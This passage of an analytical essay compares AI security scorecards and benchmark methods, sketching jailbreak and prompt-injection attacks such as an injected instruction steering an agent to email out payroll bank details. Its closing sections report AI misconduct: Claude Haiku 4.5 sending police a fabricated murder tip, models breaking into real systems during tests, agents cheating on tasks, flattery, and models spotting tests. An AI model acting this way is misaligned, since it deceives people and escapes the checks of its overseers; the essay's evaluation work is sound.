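None of these errors suggests that F5 rewrites old scores to suit itself. An October 2025 version of the page has the same scores for May to September 2025 as the current archive. The errors are also visible because F5 chose to keep its old tables public. A publisher that replaced each table with the next could have made as many mistakes without anyone being able to find them.

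### The case for secrecy

F5 could publish its prompts too, but then developers could train on them. A model trained that way might refuse those exact prompts but remain vulnerable to others. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason.

F5 has some evidence that publicising an attack changes test results. In July 2025 it reported that a multi-turn attack Microsoft had described in early 2024 was working less often over time, while two attacks F5 had developed itself still worked well. F5 suspected developers of "teaching to the test". Cisco's results from May 2026 are consistent with this. The same publicised attack had the lowest success rate of five multi-turn strategies, at 20%, compared with 30% for the highest. F5 sells testing based on its own attacks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A model that resists a well-known attack is also safer from people who use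 that attack, even if its resistance doesn't extend to other attacks.

Attackers could also use published prompts. A tested list, sorted by the models each prompt works on, would save them most of the effort that FAR.AI tries to measure. FAR.AI therefore had a good reason to withhold some attacks, but secrecy helps less when anyone can find the attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses widely known attacks in its jailbreak benchmark and measures how far each system's safety score falls under them. Other testers can obtain the same attacks, but developers can also prepare for them.

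Private test items may also be visible to the model's developer, the company with the most to gain from seeing them. To test a closed model, a publisher usually has to send its prompts to the developer's own servers, where the developer could store them.

### A simulation of private tests

Even if private test items never leak, they may not make scores more useful to buyers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market over 40 monthly rounds, with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of buyers. Each developer had an ability level in six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. The 13 benchmarks and the groups of buyers each weighted those areas differently. Developers could not see the exact weights, but they learned from their scores and used them to direct their research.

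The researchers ran the simulation 50 times for each condition using fixed rules for the decisions, and ten times with an AI model playing the developers, regulator and funders. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a developer's score and the satisfaction of the buyers whose needs best matched what it tested.

When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private in the AI-run version, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. This happened because the private tests measured a slightly different mix of abilities. To use invented numbers, suppose a model scores 50 for medical knowledge and 80 for reasoning. It would score 60.5 on a public test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. If the private version weights them equally, the same model would score 65 without being any more useful to a doctor.

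The two versions disagreed on only one benchmark, adversarial robustness, which is the closest to a security scorecard. Its gap narrowed slightly in the AI-run version and widened slightly in the rule-based one. When Dave and colleagues counted only buyers who cared mainly about safety, the results on four of the 13 benchmarks changed direction, three of them for the worse.

Dave and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards, not as predictions. They set the benchmark weights by hand, and changing the set of benchmarks changed which gaps widened. "Private" in the simulation mostly means "weighted differently", so it doesn't separate the effects of memorised questions, training for a type of task and deliberately unusual test items. When the researchers hid the results for a while but kept the weights the same, no consistent pattern remained. The simulation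 also has no attackers, so it can't help a publisher weigh the danger of releasing attack prompts that work.

A separate, smaller experiment made the evaluator dependent on developers' money. Developers paid for each submission, could make up to ten a round and keep the best score, and got early information about the private weights if they paid. In both AI-run trials, the gap between scores and satisfaction grew by about 0.01, with typical scores around 0.7. The market became less concentrated in those two trials but more concentrated in 30 rule-based ones, and either change could have been due to chance. Because the experiment introduced the fees, repeated submissions and early access together, it can't isolate the harm done by the payments.

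### Partial openness

A publisher can keep its current prompts private and still let outsiders check much of its work, for example by releasing a sample of replies with the judge's decisions. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page goes further and offers models' replies under five jailbreak methods, with decisions from different judges. Anyone can try another judge on the same replies without attacking a model.

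A scorecard publisher could do this on a smaller scale, with dangerous details removed. If an outside reviewer disagreed with the judge on 10 of 200 randomly chosen replies, the estimated disagreement rate for all replies would be 5%, give or take three points. The reviewer should pick the sample, because a publisher could pick the easy cases. FAR.AI's excerpts of real jailbreaks show readers what the attacks look like, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate because they were hand-picked.

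Publishers could also release old test sets after a delay. F5 adds so many prompts each month that it could do this regularly, although some old prompts would still work against old open-weight models. To prove that it had not altered a set in the meantime, the publisher could post a digital fingerprint of the file on the day of the test, since changing even one prompt would change the fingerprint.

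Alternatively, a trusted outsider could see the private material and repeat part of the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how its members use third parties to confirm their own safety evaluations, and scorecard publishers could do the same. Gray Swan has already shared contest data for research. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper that CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, produced with Gray Swan, Britain's AI Security Institute and several developers. This provided some outside scrutiny, but the government researchers were Gray Swan's partners, and a reviewer who wasn't involved in the project would give a buyer more reassurance.

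Publishing the test plan is cheaper and gives away less. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a public plan for testing AI security products, identifies the parts of a system that an attacker might target, such as prompts, memory and function calls. Readers can object to such a plan without seeing any test prompts.

A changelog takes almost no effort to keep. Gray Swan updated its own on 2 December 2026 to record new prompt-injection results for one model and changes to its charts. It also lets others reuse its charts and data, and invites them to report errors. They might ask why the tracker's front page lists 26 tested models for the November contest in one place and 24 in another. Perhaps two models had too few attempts to rank, in which case one line in the changelog would be enough to explain the difference.

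## Do different scorecards rank models the same way?

Scorecards often agree about the strongest and weakest models, but much less about the ones in between. A single publisher's ranking can also change with the type of attack or the month of the test. A buyer who can't check a score directly might compare it with another publisher's. If two independent tests rank the same models in the same order, that order probably reflects a real difference between them.

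### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat a published ASR as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack will succeed, which nobody can observe directly. "Conceptual coherence" means that the probabilities behind two ASRs are worth comparing. This requires tests with the same kinds of harmful goal, the same limits on the attacker, the same definition of success and the same way of counting it. "Measurement validity" means that each ASR accurately estimates its own probability.

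A medical trial would lack coherence if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. An AI test lacks validity if the prompts labeled harmful aren't. For example, one prompt set the researchers examined includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so a model could fail by giving an acceptable answer.

One study compared two ways of attacking Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The new method had an attack success rate of 89%, and its rival had 31%. But the new method's inventors collected 392 replies to each harmful request, picked the most promising one, and counted a success if it contained the forbidden material. The rival method got one reply per request. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

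Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unmodified requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with the model set to vary its replies a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The way of counting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has a 4% chance of giving in to any harmful request each time someone asks. Model B always gives in to 10% of requests and never to the rest. If a test counts any success in k tries, A's ASR is 1 − 0.96ᵏ, while B's is always 10%:

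| Tries per request | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | A |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | B |
| 50 | 87% | 10% | B |

A publisher that allows one try would rank model A first, a publisher that allows ten would rank model B first, and both rankings would be accurate for the number of tries allowed.

Judges can also create false differences between models, because a judge may make more mistakes with one model's replies than with another's. In the researchers' example, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. With the first model, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives an ASR of 46%. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives an ASR of 60%, 14 points higher. Something similar happened in a study the researchers cite, where judges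 often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Tests with the same name aren't always comparable. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original HarmBench combines its harmful requests with 16 attack methods. The version on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests directly and uses a different judge, so a model could do well on one version and badly on the other.

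### Cisco's two rankings

The 15 closed models in Conley and Chang's report ranked differently on the single-turn and multi-turn tests. The table shows nine of them. The single-turn rates for Amazon's three Nova models were calculated by adding the reported gaps to their multi-turn rates.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Rank | Multi-turn ASR | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 1 | 11.16% | 2 |
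| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 2 | 24.68% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 3 | 23.50% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 4 | 73.35% | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 5 | 43.47% | 7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 6 | 7.89% | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 7 | 88.30% | 9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 8 | 28.87% | 5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 9 | 30.85% | 6 |

A standard way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

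ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. It is 0.40 for these nine models. It would probably be higher for all 15, because the table includes all eight models whose two rates differ by more than 15 points.

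Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate was four times as high in the multi-turn test as in the single-turn test, while the Nova models' rates were 26 to 35 percentage points lower. The lower rates are odd because an attacker with several turns can stop after the first, and so should do at least as well as a single-turn attacker on the same requests. The two tests probably used different requests, and Cisco had chosen some of its prompts because they worked well.

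The way Cisco counts attacks may also explain part of the fall. It counts each attack in a conversation separately, and its conversations average 4.8 attacks. In this test, 7.89% of the attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 33% of conversations, close to the model's single-turn rate of 34%. Conley and Chang call the gaps between the two tests their "most consequential finding", but subtracting one rate from the other breaks the coherence condition. Comparing models within either test is much safer because they all faced the same kind of attack.

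In the multi-turn test, changing a single setting can affect the result more than switching models. Grok 4.1 Fast's results under its two settings differ by 44.83 points, more than twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Nova Micro.

Small differences within a test may mean nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.4 on single-turn attacks by 0.55 points, or 44 failures to 55 out of 2,006 prompts. The 95% margin of error for that difference is:

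1.96 × √(0.0219 × 0.9781 ÷ 2,006 + 0.0274 × 0.9726 ÷ 2,006) = 0.96 points

The margin of error is larger than the lead, so these totals can't show which model is better. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might show it if most of the prompts that worked against Claude also worked against GPT-5.4, but Cisco's report gives only totals. The multi-turn gap between the same two models is 13.5 points, which is too large to be due to chance, even if attacks within a conversation always succeeded or failed together.

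Six of the 15 models are effectively tied, though a ranked table would put them in six different places. Their multi-turn attack success rates fall between 11.16% and 13.53%, a gap well within the margin of error.

### Models that can't change

F5 adds new prompts each month, so a model's CASI score can change even if the model doesn't. Open-weight models can show how much, because they stay fixed. If an open-weight model's score changes, either F5 changed the test or the host changed its setup, for example by adding a filter or standing instructions.

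These are F5 Labs' scores for six models in 2026, with a dash where F5 gave no score:

| Model | Type | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open-weight | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Open-weight | — | — | 83.68 | 94.65 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | — | — | 46.58 | 74.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Closed | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
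| GPT-5.5 | Closed | — | 65.35 | 78.47 | — |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B lost 15 points in June and had regained them all by August. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano fell and recovered in almost the same way. Two unrelated companies are unlikely to have weakened and then repaired their models in the same months, so the test probably changed.

All seven models that appear in both the May and June tables lost points. F5 Labs' *Topic Bridge* (2026) describes a prompt injection technique, added to F5's test in June, that gradually leads a model from the user's topic to the attacker's instruction. F5's commentary that month nevertheless described the drop as a decline in the Qwen models, whose parameters had not changed.

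All six models in both the July and August tables scored higher in August, by 4.5 to 15.6 points. New attacks should make a test harder, so F5 may also have retired some prompts or changed how it marks replies. F5 published the tables without explaining the rise.

The change affected some models far more than others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gained 28 points, while NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra gained 11. xAI's Grok 4.3, a closed model, went from 16.25 in July to 70.28 in August. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) rightly compares Grok 4.3's August score with the 45.20 that its successor, Grok 4.5, received the same month. The newer model looks much less secure in that comparison, but it would look much more secure if compared with Grok 4.3's July score.

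This casts doubt on F5's description of GPT-5.5's 13-point rise between June and July as the "most dramatic improvement" on the board. Qwen3.5-397B rose by 3.55 points in the same month. If that roughly measures the effect of changes in the test, about 9.6 points of GPT-5.5's rise remain unexplained. The other models in both tables moved by less than 4 points either way, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5.5's rise.

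However, OpenAI may not have improved the model either. GPT-5.5's ARS score hardly changed. F5's capability figure for the model rose from 38.4% to 50.4%, while the figures fell for the other five models that appear in both tables. The price implied by F5's cost column more than tripled. F5 may have recorded a different version or reasoning setting in July, which would explain all of these changes.

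F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) sensibly advises buyers to trust a high score more when it comes from a dated release with several months of results than when it comes from a model its developer keeps updating. But it treats a 29-point fall by MiniMax-M2.5 between April and May as volatility in the model. F5 had added another new attack that month, and a model can be unusually weak against a new attack without having changed. F5's *AI attack surface* warns security chiefs that models' security profiles "can shift after deployment". Closed models can change, but F5's monthly scores alone can't show that they have.

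F5 could largely solve this problem by reusing a small, private set of prompts every month. If a closed model's score on those prompts changed while open-weight models' scores did not, its developer had probably changed something. Some exam boards similarly reuse a few questions to compare one year's paper with the next.

### F5 and Cisco on the same models

F5 and Cisco published scores for at least seven of the same models in or shortly before May 2026. The CASI scores below are from May, and the ARS scores are the latest F5 had published by then.

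| Model | F5 CASI | F5 ARS | Cisco multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 94.57 | 13.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.15 | 95.01 | 12.97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.99 | 94.33 | 13.36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.93 | 90.51 | 16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.42 | 85.68 | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 87.22 | 12.61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 91.90 | 12.18% |

The rank correlation between CASI and Cisco's multi-turn results is −0.39, so the two rankings are, if anything, opposed. GPT-5.4 Mini is last on CASI and first on Cisco's test. ARS is a fairer comparison with Cisco's test because both involve attackers who adapt. Their correlation is 0.29, and both rank GPT-5.4 last.

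Neither figure is strong evidence. With seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79, positive or negative, before chance is an unlikely explanation. The five models that Cisco ranks highest in this comparison are also within 1.4 points of one another, so their order is mostly noise.

The correlation also depends on which models are compared. These seven are all fairly strong, partly because F5's tables show only the top ten. Google's Gemini 3 Pro would come last on both lists, since F5 scored it at 64.44 in March and its May score was still far below those of the other seven. Adding it raises the correlation between CASI and Cisco's results from −0.39 to 0.07. Including several very weak models would show much more agreement, but it wouldn't help a buyer choose among the strong ones.

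Other tests agree with F5 about some of the best and worst models. In August, F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found Grok 4.5 the cheapest of four models to break. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) also cites an outside study of a jailbreak that hides harmful requests in stories. The attack succeeded 35% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. F5 argues that CASI must measure something real because the models that did best in the study also rank highest on its leaderboard. This is fair evidence that CASI can separate very strong models from very weak ones. However, F5 added the same attack to its own test that month, so any later agreement with the study will partly reflect the shared attack.

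The publishers give conflicting evidence about whether reasoning makes models safer. Cisco found Grok 4.1 Fast much safer with reasoning on. In October 2025, F5 also found that a related model, Grok 4 Fast, scored 10 points higher with reasoning, and suggested that reasoning brought "meaningful security benefits". By June 2026, F5 had concluded that the reasoning version of a model "reliably scores worse", with Grok 4.20 scoring 9.18 with reasoning and 51.95 without it. These are different models under different attacks, so all three results may be correct. A buyer has no general rule and needs a score for the setting they plan to use. F5 Labs' newest table makes this easier by including the setting in some names, such as "Grok 4.7 High" and "Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort".

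### When only some models have filters

Because Artificial Analysis leaves filters on for closed models but not for open-weight ones, its scores can mislead anyone comparing the two groups.

Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model each refuse 80% of harmful requests, and a filter would catch half of the rest. Testing the closed model with its developer's filter and the open-weight model without one gives scores of 90% and 80%. The closed model looks safer, although both refuse equally often. A company that ran the open-weight model behind the same filter would get 90% too.

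A filter can change a model's published grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates two models from the French developer Mistral "Good" with a filter that checks their replies and "Fair" without one.

Cisco tries to test every model without added guardrails, so Cisco and Artificial Analysis could rank the same open-weight model quite differently without either making a mistake. Comparing open-weight models only with one another avoids this problem, and Artificial Analysis publishes a separate chart for them.

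### Changing the weights

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorecard that lets readers change some of its assumptions. It groups 19 public benchmarks under the four large-scale risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The researchers tested 18 models on 1,188 items. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a realistic setting, with invented documents and an earlier conversation.

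Rewriting test items reduces the risk that a model has memorised them, but it can change what they measure. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did.

The dashboard and F5's August ranking agree on the top two models but agree little on the order below them. Six models have both a dashboard score and a known place in F5's ranking, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.54, almost entirely because Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 take the top two places on both lists. F5 ranks the other four, from best to worst, as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5. The dashboard ranks them as GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, so the correlation among these four is −0.40. Grok 4.5 was last of 31 models on F5's board but ninth of 18 on the dashboard. Some disagreement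 is to be expected, because the dashboard covers topics that CASI does not, such as manipulation and the pursuit of power.

Readers can choose between a model's average score and its worst-case score, which counts only its worst response to each item. The worst-case scores are 15 to 37 points lower than the averages, but the order of the models hardly changes, with a correlation of 0.99. A small Llama model moves the most, from 11th to 13th. The choice of score therefore makes little difference to a buyer who only wants the best model available, but it matters a lot if the model has to reach a certain standard.

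The choice of risks changes the order more. The overall score appears to be a plain average of the four categories. In the worst-case view, xAI leads Z.ai by 59.6 to 59.3. Counting the loss-of-control category twice would put Z.ai ahead by 60.4 to 59.7.

The dashboard reports prompt injection separately and doesn't count it towards the overall score. Mistral comes last of nine developers overall, with 17.9, but scores 86.0 on prompt injection, ahead of Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek. Some buyers will care more about that result than about the overall score.

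Readers can also make a model's capability count against it, because a more capable model could do more damage if it helped an attacker. Emmerson and colleagues combine the safety score s with a capability score c from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The reader sets w, the weight on capability. With w at zero, only safety counts, and Claude Sonnet 5 beats OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120b by 87.85 to 83.52. F5's August tables give the two models capability scores of 41.7 and 23.8, taken from the same index, though perhaps from a different version. With those figures and w at 0.2:

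- **Claude Sonnet 5:** 87.85^0.8 × 58.3^0.2 = 80.9
- **GPT-oss-120b:** 83.52^0.8 × 76.2^0.2 = 82.0

The less capable model moves ahead once w passes about 0.16. F5's RTP column instead treats capability as a benefit. In August, Claude Sonnet 5 had a better RTP than Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.75 to 0.68. With F5's capability figures, the dashboard ranks Haiku 4.5 above Sonnet 5 at every weight the reader can choose.

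## Does a high score mean a safer model in use?

Most security scorecards measure only part of how well a model resists real attackers. A buyer might still take a high score to mean that the model will resist them, that a product built on it will too, or that the model behaves well when nobody is attacking it. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people who had tried their dashboard how well they understood it. Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. These were volunteers rating their own understanding, so the true number could be lower.

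### Known attacks and determined attackers

F5 Labs describes CASI as a measure of how vulnerable a model is to "common" attacks. A model needs to withstand these attacks because anyone can find them online. But a determined attacker learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt.

The people in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest could adapt their attacks, and some attacks succeeded against every ranked model. If contestants had divided their messages evenly among the models, attacks would have succeeded about 700 times against even the most resistant one. Software can also adapt. Conley and Chang cite an automated attacker that succeeded more than 90% of the time within five turns against a sample of models.

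Scores can still help buyers avoid the weakest models, which gives real protection because models differ greatly even against attackers who adapt. Each of Cisco's five multi-turn strategies had a success rate about 80 to 89 percentage points higher against the weakest model than against the strongest. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks succeeded 38 times as often against the weakest model as against the toughest.

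It is less clear whether tests that use known attacks show which models to avoid. In August, F5 ranked NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra fifth on CASI and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ninth. In November's contest, a newer Terra was the hardest model to break and a newer Nemotron was the easiest. The reversal is only suggestive because the model versions differed. A fairer check would run both tests on the same versions in the same week.

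### Weak models that look secure

An attack on an AI agent often works only if the agent completes several steps correctly. For example, a hidden instruction might tell an office assistant to find the payroll file, open it, copy the bank details, write an email and send it to an outside address. A model that fails partway through will not leak anything, even if it was following the instruction.

Suppose a model follows a malicious instruction with probability w and completes each of k steps with probability c. Then:

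ASR = w × cᵏ

Take two models that each follow the instruction 20% of the time, on a task with five steps. The strong model completes each step 95% of the time and the weak one 60%:

- **Strong model:** 0.20 × 0.95⁵ = 15.5%
- **Weak model:** 0.20 × 0.60⁵ = 1.6%

The weak model's resistance rate is 98.4% and the strong model's is 84.5%, although they are equally easy to mislead. The weak model would also complete only 8% of legitimate five-step tasks, which makes it too unreliable to use for them.

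Some models may score well on F5's ARS, where attackers target a whole system, because they are less capable. In August 2026, Microsoft's small Phi-4 scored 86.14 on ARS, ahead of MiniMax M2.7 with 83.09, though F5 gave them capability scores of 4.9% and 38.1%. In December 2025, Phi-4 was almost 8 points behind GPT-5 on CASI but more than 5 points ahead on ARS, as we would expect if Phi-4 were bad at carrying out complicated attacks.

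Models from the same family make a better comparison, since their training is probably more alike. In July 2026, Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.04 on ARS, while the larger and more capable 122B and 27B versions scored 89.81 and 88.23. The gaps are small, and F5 gives no margins of error.

Low capability can't explain the whole ranking, though. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest ARS in the July table, 98.26, and was also one of the most capable models in it. The rank correlation between ARS and capability was 0.21 among July's ten models and −0.39 among August's, and either figure could easily be due to chance.

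A publisher could check whether a model resisted an attack or just wasn't capable of carrying it out by also giving it a harmless version of the same job, such as finding the holiday rota and emailing it to a colleague. In the example, dividing each model's attack success rate by its completion rate on the harmless job would give 20% for both. If a model can't do the harmless job, the publisher should leave the result blank.

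### Capable models that look safe

General ability can also raise a safety score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happened. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and found the single scale that captured the most variation between the models, about 71%. Each model's position on that scale was its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

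MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench tracked general ability at least as closely as most of them did. A developer could raise its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

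According to Conley and Chang's summary, the same study found that resistance to a fixed set of attacks also rose with capability, while resistance to adaptive attacks rose much less. That is a reason to prefer scorecards with adaptive attacks. But a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out, because a test that gave random scores would have one too.

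I think the reason a model scores higher matters more to researchers and regulators than to buyers. If a model gives truer answers because it is more capable, its customers still get truer answers. Researchers who want to know whether safety methods are improving need to separate the effect of those methods from the effect of greater capability.

The models in that study are now old, and recent results show that capability does not guarantee security. In March 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5 scored 49.8 on F5's capability measure, second only to Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.0, but its CASI security score was 37.56, compared with 96.61 for Opus. Among the ten models in F5's August CASI table, the rank correlation between security and capability was a weak 0.26.

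A 2025 survey by Becker and colleagues examined 210 AI safety benchmarks. According to Conley and Chang's summary, many had technical faults, such as biased data, test items that had leaked into training, and poor treatment of probability. Many also measured a stand-in for safety. For example, a benchmark might count replies like "I can't help with that" instead of testing whether a model's replies would help an attacker. The survey also found that developers have incentives to game results. It recommended that benchmarks draw on established risk management and measurement theory, which few did.

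Another of the survey's criticisms is that benchmarks miss "unknown unknowns". A benchmark can include only the failures its designers have thought of, and companies keep finding new uses for these models.

### From a bare model to a product

Companies rarely deploy a model on its own. They add a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and usually connect the model to tools, private data and guardrails. Conley and Chang say their results do not describe products with system prompts, filters or custom software around the model.

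These additions can make a product much safer or much less safe than the model's score implies. Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast and MLCommons' ratings of Mistral's models showed that a reasoning setting or a filter can matter a lot. The system prompt may matter just as much. Grok 3 had scored as low as 17.94 on CASI. Grok 4.20 did much better, but F5 could not tell whether the improvement came from the model itself or only from its system prompt. If even half of the improvement came from the prompt, a buyer who wrote a different one might get a very different result.

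The realistic settings in Emmerson and colleagues' tests imitate a product, with a system prompt and some pressure to finish the task. However, their worst-case scores also include responses to simple rewording, so the gap between those scores and the averages can't be attributed to the product setting alone.

The effect of a guardrail is easy to overestimate. The attack success rate for the product is:

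product ASR = model's ASR × (1 − share of the remaining attacks that the guardrail catches)

Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed against a model, and a vendor's guardrail catches 90 of the 100. If the guardrail caught nine of the ten successful attacks, only one would get through. But it may mostly catch obvious attacks that the model already refuses. If it catches only four of the ten, the product's attack success rate is 6%. A buyer should ask the vendor how many attacks the guardrail catches among those that succeed against the chosen model.

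A model's connections to other software create weaknesses that a test of the model may miss. In November 2025, F5 reported seven newly disclosed "zero-click" attacks on ChatGPT, which need no action from the victim. F5 said the attacks had weakened the security of the layer that connects GPT-5 to other systems. GPT-5's CASI score still rose that month, from 78.96 to 80.31, and its ARS stayed at 81.88, so neither score reflected the problem.

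A model tested without safeguards can also be riskier than the released product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have. They had also been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The same models might have behaved quite differently in a released product.

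A buyer can measure these effects by running the same attacks four times: on the bare model, then with the system prompt, then with tools and data, and then with guardrails. With 200 attacks, a success rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to spot a large change.

### The false police tip

Claude Haiku 4.5 led both of F5's tables in June 2026 and ranked second in both in July. On 18 July, during an automated test at Anthropic, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

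Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Haiku was assigned to visit randomly chosen web pages, make up an example task for each and carry it out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

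One of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Haiku wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. This was false, and the page did not describe a suspect.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said the cases in its report had minimal impact, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

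The harm came from sending an invented statement to real investigators. A jailbreak score could not have predicted this, because nobody tried to trick the model. Asking a model to make up a task for a web page is harmless, and a well-behaved model should agree to it. The tip would probably also have passed a judge looking for dangerous content, since it contains no threats, abuse or instructions for a crime.

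The case doesn't prove that F5's scores are wrong, because F5 tests something else. But F5 encourages a broader reading of them when it says that ARS reflects a model's ability to "stay aligned and secure during complex workflows". A buyer could reasonably take "aligned" to include not lying to the police.

The case also does not show that Haiku is worse than its competitors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or a rate. Anthropic found most of the cases by going back through records of its own tests, so a developer that did not do this could have similar cases without knowing about them.

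### Testing conduct when nobody attacks

Some newer scorecards do test how agents behave during ordinary work. Gray Swan measures how often an agent cheats to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gray Swan also tests for flattery and for "dark patterns", or manipulative design. Hydrogen's rates were 17.0% for flattery and 30.7% for dark patterns. The loss-of-control category on Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard includes deception.

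Models that behave better may also resist attack better. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon rank in that order on cheating, chemical weapons and biological weapons. This is very weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six.

Conduct tests can also be unreliable, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic had tested earlier models in invented situations that gave them a chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 covers the model's behaviour as an agent but leaves out its full results on these tests. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the explanation that Haiku often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real situation.

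Dramatic tests can also miss more ordinary misconduct. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's claim that its newer models no longer show the behaviour behind the blackmail. A model that would never blackmail anyone might still fill in a form with made-up facts. A test closer to real use would give an agent ordinary errands on copies of real websites and count how often it submitted false information to a court, a hospital or a tip line.

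Measuring how often an agent files false reports would take many runs. If a tester sees no false reports in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent doing 10,000 tasks a day would file about 30 false reports a day.

### Comparing scores with real incidents

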